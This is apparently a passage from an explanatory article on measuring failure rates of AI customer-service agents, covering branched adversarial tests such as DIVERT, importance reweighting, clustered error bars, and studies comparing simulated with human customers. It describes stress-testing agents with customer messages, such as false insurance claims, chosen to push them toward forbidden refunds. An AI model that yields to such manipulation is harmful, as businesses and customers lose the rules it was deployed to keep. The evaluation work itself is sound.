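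A test in which every customer makes the false claim gives a failure rate of 30%. That is correct for customers who make the claim, but it is 19 times the rate across all customers. If 10% of customers made the claim, the overall rate would be 3.9%, and the test would still give 30%.

DIVERT comes close to such a test, but its failure counts do not give a failure rate with real customers. Nakash and colleagues choose the changed messages to alter the agent's behavior, not to match how often customers send them.

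Full runs don't give a failure rate with real customers either. τ-bench uses hand-picked tasks, and about half of its airline tasks call for a refusal, though the share among an airline's real customers may be different. Measures such as pass^k average over the same tasks, so they have the same limitation.

The 30% failure rate is still useful for deciding what to repair first. With 100,000 conversations a month, the airline in the example would have 600 failures after false claims and 980 after everything else. The 2% of customers who make false claims would account for 38% of the failures.

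### Reweighting the results

An evaluator who knows how often the test used each kind of message can correct for the difference. If the test used kind m in a share q(m) of its n conversations, and Yᵢ is 1 when conversation i failed and 0 when it succeeded, the corrected estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ × p(mᵢ) / q(mᵢ).

This method, called importance sampling, gives less weight to failures whose messages are more common in the test than among customers, and more weight to those whose messages are rarer.

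Suppose the agent fails in 30 of 100 test conversations with the false claim and in 1 of 100 without it. The raw failure rate is 31 in 200, or 15.5%. Each failure after a false claim gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the one failure without the claim gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted estimate is (30 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96)/200 = 0.0158, or 1.58%, which is the true rate.

The one ordinary failure counts 49 times as much in the estimate as a failure after a false claim. If the test had happened to produce no ordinary failures, the estimate would have been 0.6%, and with two it would have been 2.6%. Testing more false claims would barely reduce this uncertainty. With 1,000 conversations split equally between the two groups, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.39 for 1,000 conversations in the customers' natural mix. The mix that minimizes the standard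 error contains about 9% false claims and lowers it only to 0.34. A test with many difficult messages can therefore be good at finding failures but measure their rate less precisely than plain sampling.

Reweighting works only if every message that leads to failures can appear in the test. If all the test customers make the false claim, each failure gets a weight of 0.02 and the estimate is 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6%. This is too low because it leaves out failures in conversations without the false claim. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* and mix some of the original customer distribution into the test as a safeguard. If a tenth of the test conversations follow that distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

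A very small chance of testing a message is little better than no chance. Suppose only 2 of 200 test conversations are ordinary, so each has a weight of 98. Usually neither fails and the estimate stays near 0.6%, but a single failure adds 49 percentage points. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often a model fails on a fixed prompt, calls the same problem "under-coverage".

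The evaluator also needs to know how often customers send each kind of message. Kim, Gu and colleagues knew the equivalent frequencies because they used school math problems in which a program filled in the names and numbers. They made about 100,000 versions of each problem, all equally likely by definition. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. With one model and problem, 82% of the failures involved the fraction 2/7. By testing failure-prone versions more often and reweighting the results, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer model answers to estimate the failure rate with the same precision.

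No airline has such a list of its customers' messages, but an airline could read a random sample of old conversations and count the customers who claimed insurance they lacked. If 10 of 500 did, the 95% interval for their share would run from about 1.1% to 3.6%. Even if the airline knew the agent's failure rates exactly, 30% with these customers and 1% with the others, the overall failure rate could be between 1.3% and 2.1%.

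Customers in old conversations were also responding to the previous agent or to human staff. A new agent that refuses more bluntly may provoke more false claims, so the old frequencies can mislead much as look-ahead bias does. The test messages also have to be typical of their kind. A customer who quotes an invented insurance number may be harder to refuse than one who writes "I thought I had insurance", and the 30% might apply only to customers like the first.

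For DIVERT, the evaluator would also have to work out q(m), the share of branches with each kind of message, which they could do by labeling and counting the branches. But every branch contains a replacement message that a model wrote to challenge the agent, so routine replies may be missing altogether. The full runs that DIVERT starts with could supply those replies, if the simulated customer behaved like real ones.

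### Forty branches from eight conversations

A measured rate also needs a margin of error, and branches make that margin easy to understate. Five branches from one snapshot share any mistake made before it, so they contain less information than five separate conversations.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

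1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here n is the average number of branches per prefix, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two branches with the same prefix. ρ is 0 if the prefix makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if the prefix fully determines it. Dividing the total number of branches by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

With 40 branches from eight prefixes and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the branches give about as much information as 13 independent runs. If 10 of the 40 fail, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 25% ± 13 points, but the corrected interval is ± 23 points. More branches from the same eight prefixes would add little, since even 800 would give only about as much information as 16 independent runs. It would be better to start new conversations.

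Corrections of this size occur in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when the calculation accounted for the groups. Accounting for the groups nearly doubled the standard error on a set of math problems in several languages, but raised it by only a tenth on another reading test.

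Miller's method doesn't require a guess at the correlation. With sᵢ꜀ as the score of branch i in group c, s̄ as the average score and N as the number of branches, the corrected standard error is

√(SE² + (1/N²) Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum takes every pair of branches in the same group. A pair that both fail, or both succeed, makes it larger, and a pair with different outcomes makes it smaller. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does the calculation.

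The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a group. In DIVERT, grouping by task is safer than grouping by prefix, because a branch can start from another branch and all conversations about one task share a customer and an answer key. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for this method and warns that with 11 to 20, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12%. The 50 airline tasks just meet this minimum, but eight prefixes fall far short.

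### When no run fails

Good agents may pass every run in a small test, and an evaluator might then report a failure rate of zero. What the runs support is an upper limit. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model gets through its next n tasks without failing, when the tasks arrive as often as they do in real use. If the failure rate is θ (theta) and the conversations are independent, that probability is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of θ at which it drops to 5%:

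θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n.

| Independent conversations, none failed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Forty branches from eight prefixes do not support the 7.2% upper limit on the failure rate. If outcomes from the same prefix have a correlation of 0.5, the branches count as about 13 independent runs, and the limit is about 20%. The correlation can't be estimated when every outcome is the same, so a cautious evaluator would count only the eight prefixes and report a limit of 31%.

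The limit also applies only to the kinds of conversation in the test. Suppose 300 independent conversations with the false insurance claim all end correctly. The agent then probably fails after fewer than 1% of such claims. If 2% of customers make the claim, these failures would add at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The result gives no limit on the failure rate for the other 98% of customers.

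A test in the customers' natural mix can miss rare failures. If one customer in 1,000 sends a message after which the agent always fails, there is a 74% chance that 300 conversations will include no such message. The airline could truthfully report an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate and still fail 100 of its 100,000 customers a month in the same way, perhaps by opening someone else's account. Branches can test a rare message directly if someone has thought of it.

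Finally, the limit covers only failures that the scoring can detect, so with a final-state check it leaves out near misses.

### Testing the simulators with people

A company without suitable records has to rely on the simulated customer to send each kind of message about as often as real customers do. In 2026, two studies compared simulated customers with people playing the same role. Both used τ-bench tasks, which assign each person a request, so the results concern how customers pursue a request, not how many customers have it. For example, a person whose brief mentions insurance can't show how many of an airline's customers claim to have it.

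In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks. Three people did each task, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent failed in 36.4% of the conversations with people. It failed less often with most of the general-purpose models, and in 22.2% of conversations with the most favorable one.

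The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. In one shop task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for a name and zip code with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and finished in three turns.

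Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people had the opposite effect, with success rates below 63.6%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the brief, not to realism. A simulator can therefore overestimate or underestimate the success rate.

To measure the error, they sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rate with a simulator and with people. Separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 percentage points on this measure, so we can hardly expect a simulator to do better. GPT-OSS-120B, which plays the customer in nearly all of the DIVERT experiments, was off by 15.5 points. The measure leaves out the direction of the gap, so it doesn't show whether DIVERT's agents looked better or worse than they would have with people.

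A simulator can behave much like a person and still produce the wrong success rate. GPT-5.1 was among the most human-like simulators overall, but the success rate it produced was off by 17.2 points, compared with 8.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which behaved much less like a person. Telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration raised its error on 50 tasks from 18 to 29 points.

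*CUEing User Simulators* found the same with 483 of the human conversations. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer and no added personality, the agent's success rate was within 9 points of its rate with human customers. Adding personalities from an earlier method made the messages more human-like but increased the error to 22 points. The paper's own method reduced the error with one of three models, made little difference with another and increased it with the third. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which compared simulated and human ratings of AI assistants, also found that making simulated messages more like those of real users did not always bring the simulated ratings closer to the human ones.

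A company also has to decide whether its failure rate should count broken rules, dissatisfied customers or both. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the final-state check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Faulty answer keys must explain some of this disagreement, but a customer also has good reason to be satisfied with a prohibited refund and may be dissatisfied with a correct refusal.

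### Participants in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked which customers a simulator represents worst. They ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each with the same agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

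In the United States, the researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The last column shows the average gap between people and the simulated customer across the six difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
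| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent served older speakers of African American Vernacular English worst, although that group had only 22 people. In 45.8% of their conversations, it took the right type of action but got the details wrong, twice as often as with older speakers of Standard American English. The difference between the two dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because the groups also differed in race, the study can't show that dialect alone caused the difference. The differences between countries were small enough that they could be due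 to chance.

The researchers chose the 18 tasks so that the agent would average 50% with the simulated customer. Its average with speakers of Standard American English was almost the same, 50.6%, but the gap at a typical level of difficulty was nearly 12 points. The averages were close because errors in opposite directions canceled out. A company whose customers brought a different mix of easy and hard requests could not count on the errors canceling out.

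The simulator's errors were fairly consistent in direction. It understated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five. In the other countries, the simulator also overstated the agent's success rate on the easiest tasks.

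Part of this pattern probably comes from the design. The same five runs set each task's difficulty level and served as the simulated result. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs a third of the time, and it would then do better with almost any new set of customers. Likewise, some tasks succeeded in all five runs by luck. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. Reusing the runs cannot explain the difference between dialects, since both groups did the same tasks.

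The people in both studies were acting, which affects how to interpret their lower success rates. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator, and the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9%. Roughly half of the conversations failed with either type of customer, so failures that were purely the agent's fault were, if anything, more common with the simulator. Someone who misreads a brief about a stranger's keyboard might describe their own correctly. But real customers are confused about other things, and an agent has to cope with that confusion.

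### Simulators that break their brief

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured whether the simulated customer follows its instructions, not whether it is realistic. For each of 375 tasks from an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank, a language model turned the customer's brief and the general rules for simulators into a list of about six requirements. A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulated customer meets all of them.

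With GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and seven different models playing the customer, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% overall and from 64% to 92% on the airline tasks. Of the successful conversations, 24.4% contained at least one breach by the customer.

The most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated customer of the telephone company opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. Such breaches hardly changed the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. If customers identify themselves at once, a company can't learn whether its agent would have asked for identification. Breaches in which the customer strayed from the goal, such as accepting a forbidden outcome or leaving too early, were less than a third as common but lowered the success rate by 51.5 points on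 average.

The scores are uncertain. The model that wrote the requirements also judged the conversations, and each task ran only once per simulator. In 54 telephone conversations, the customer failed to carry out a required step on the phone, and in 23 of them the judge still found every requirement met.

Jain and Sandhu point out that a perfect score would not make a simulator realistic. Many real customers give their name and number at once. The score is more useful for deciding whether a conversation tested what its author intended.

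### When a ranking survives

Simulated customers remain useful because they are cheap and can repeat the same test after every change to the agent. In Jain and Sandhu's test, simulating the customer's side of a conversation cost under two cents with Gemma-31B, an open model from Google that followed its instructions in 84.5% of conversations. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, people needed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. A company choosing between two agents may not need the failure rate itself, only which agent fails less often. If a simulator overstates both agents' scores by ten points, the better agent still scores higher.

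The order is safe if one agent fails less often after every kind of message, because then it has the lower failure rate whatever the frequencies. Otherwise the frequencies can decide. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, A, competes with a more suspicious agent, B:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails after a false insurance claim | 30% | 5% |
| Fails in other conversations | 1% | 2% |
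| Failure rate if 2% of customers make the claim | 1.58% | 2.06% |
| Failure rate if 10% make it | 3.9% | 2.3% |

Agent B performs better than A only if more than about 3.8% of customers make the false claim. B therefore scores far higher in a test that always uses the claim, while A scores higher when the simulated customer never lies. Neither result shows which agent is better for a particular airline.

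A simulated customer's manner can also favor one agent over another. A customer who volunteers a zip code helps an agent that forgets to ask for it, but not one that always asks. A customer who praises everything hides differences between agents. In tests by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, where users make things with an agent's help, a simulated user wanted a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files and the other only wrote instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

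The same researchers ranked nine agents using simulated users and compared these rankings with one based on about 1,000 real sessions per agent. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of agents in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The highest agreement among the six simulators was 0.67, with six of the 36 pairs reversed. The simulator with the highest overall score in their evaluation reached 0.44, with ten pairs reversed. Simulation helped show which agents were better, but a company using it to choose between two similar agents could easily have picked the wrong one.

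Those users were making web apps and designs. The question is still open for customer service, because both studies that had people play the customer used a single agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did repeat part of their study with a second agent, but only to check that the simulators' ranking stayed the same.

An evaluator can at least remove some of the noise by giving both agents the same tasks, as Miller recommends. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them task by task halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula yields a half. The lower variance makes a small lead easier to detect, whether it comes from a real difference between the agents or from the simulator's bias.

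Only people can expose that bias. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing many agents with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. If agents fail with about 35% of people, estimating the difference between two agents with a 95% interval of ±15 points takes about 80 independent conversations with each agent, and an interval of ±5 points takes about 700. Giving both agents the same tasks may reduce these numbers. A company can confirm a large lead with a modest number of people, but checking a lead of two or three points would take thousands of conversations.
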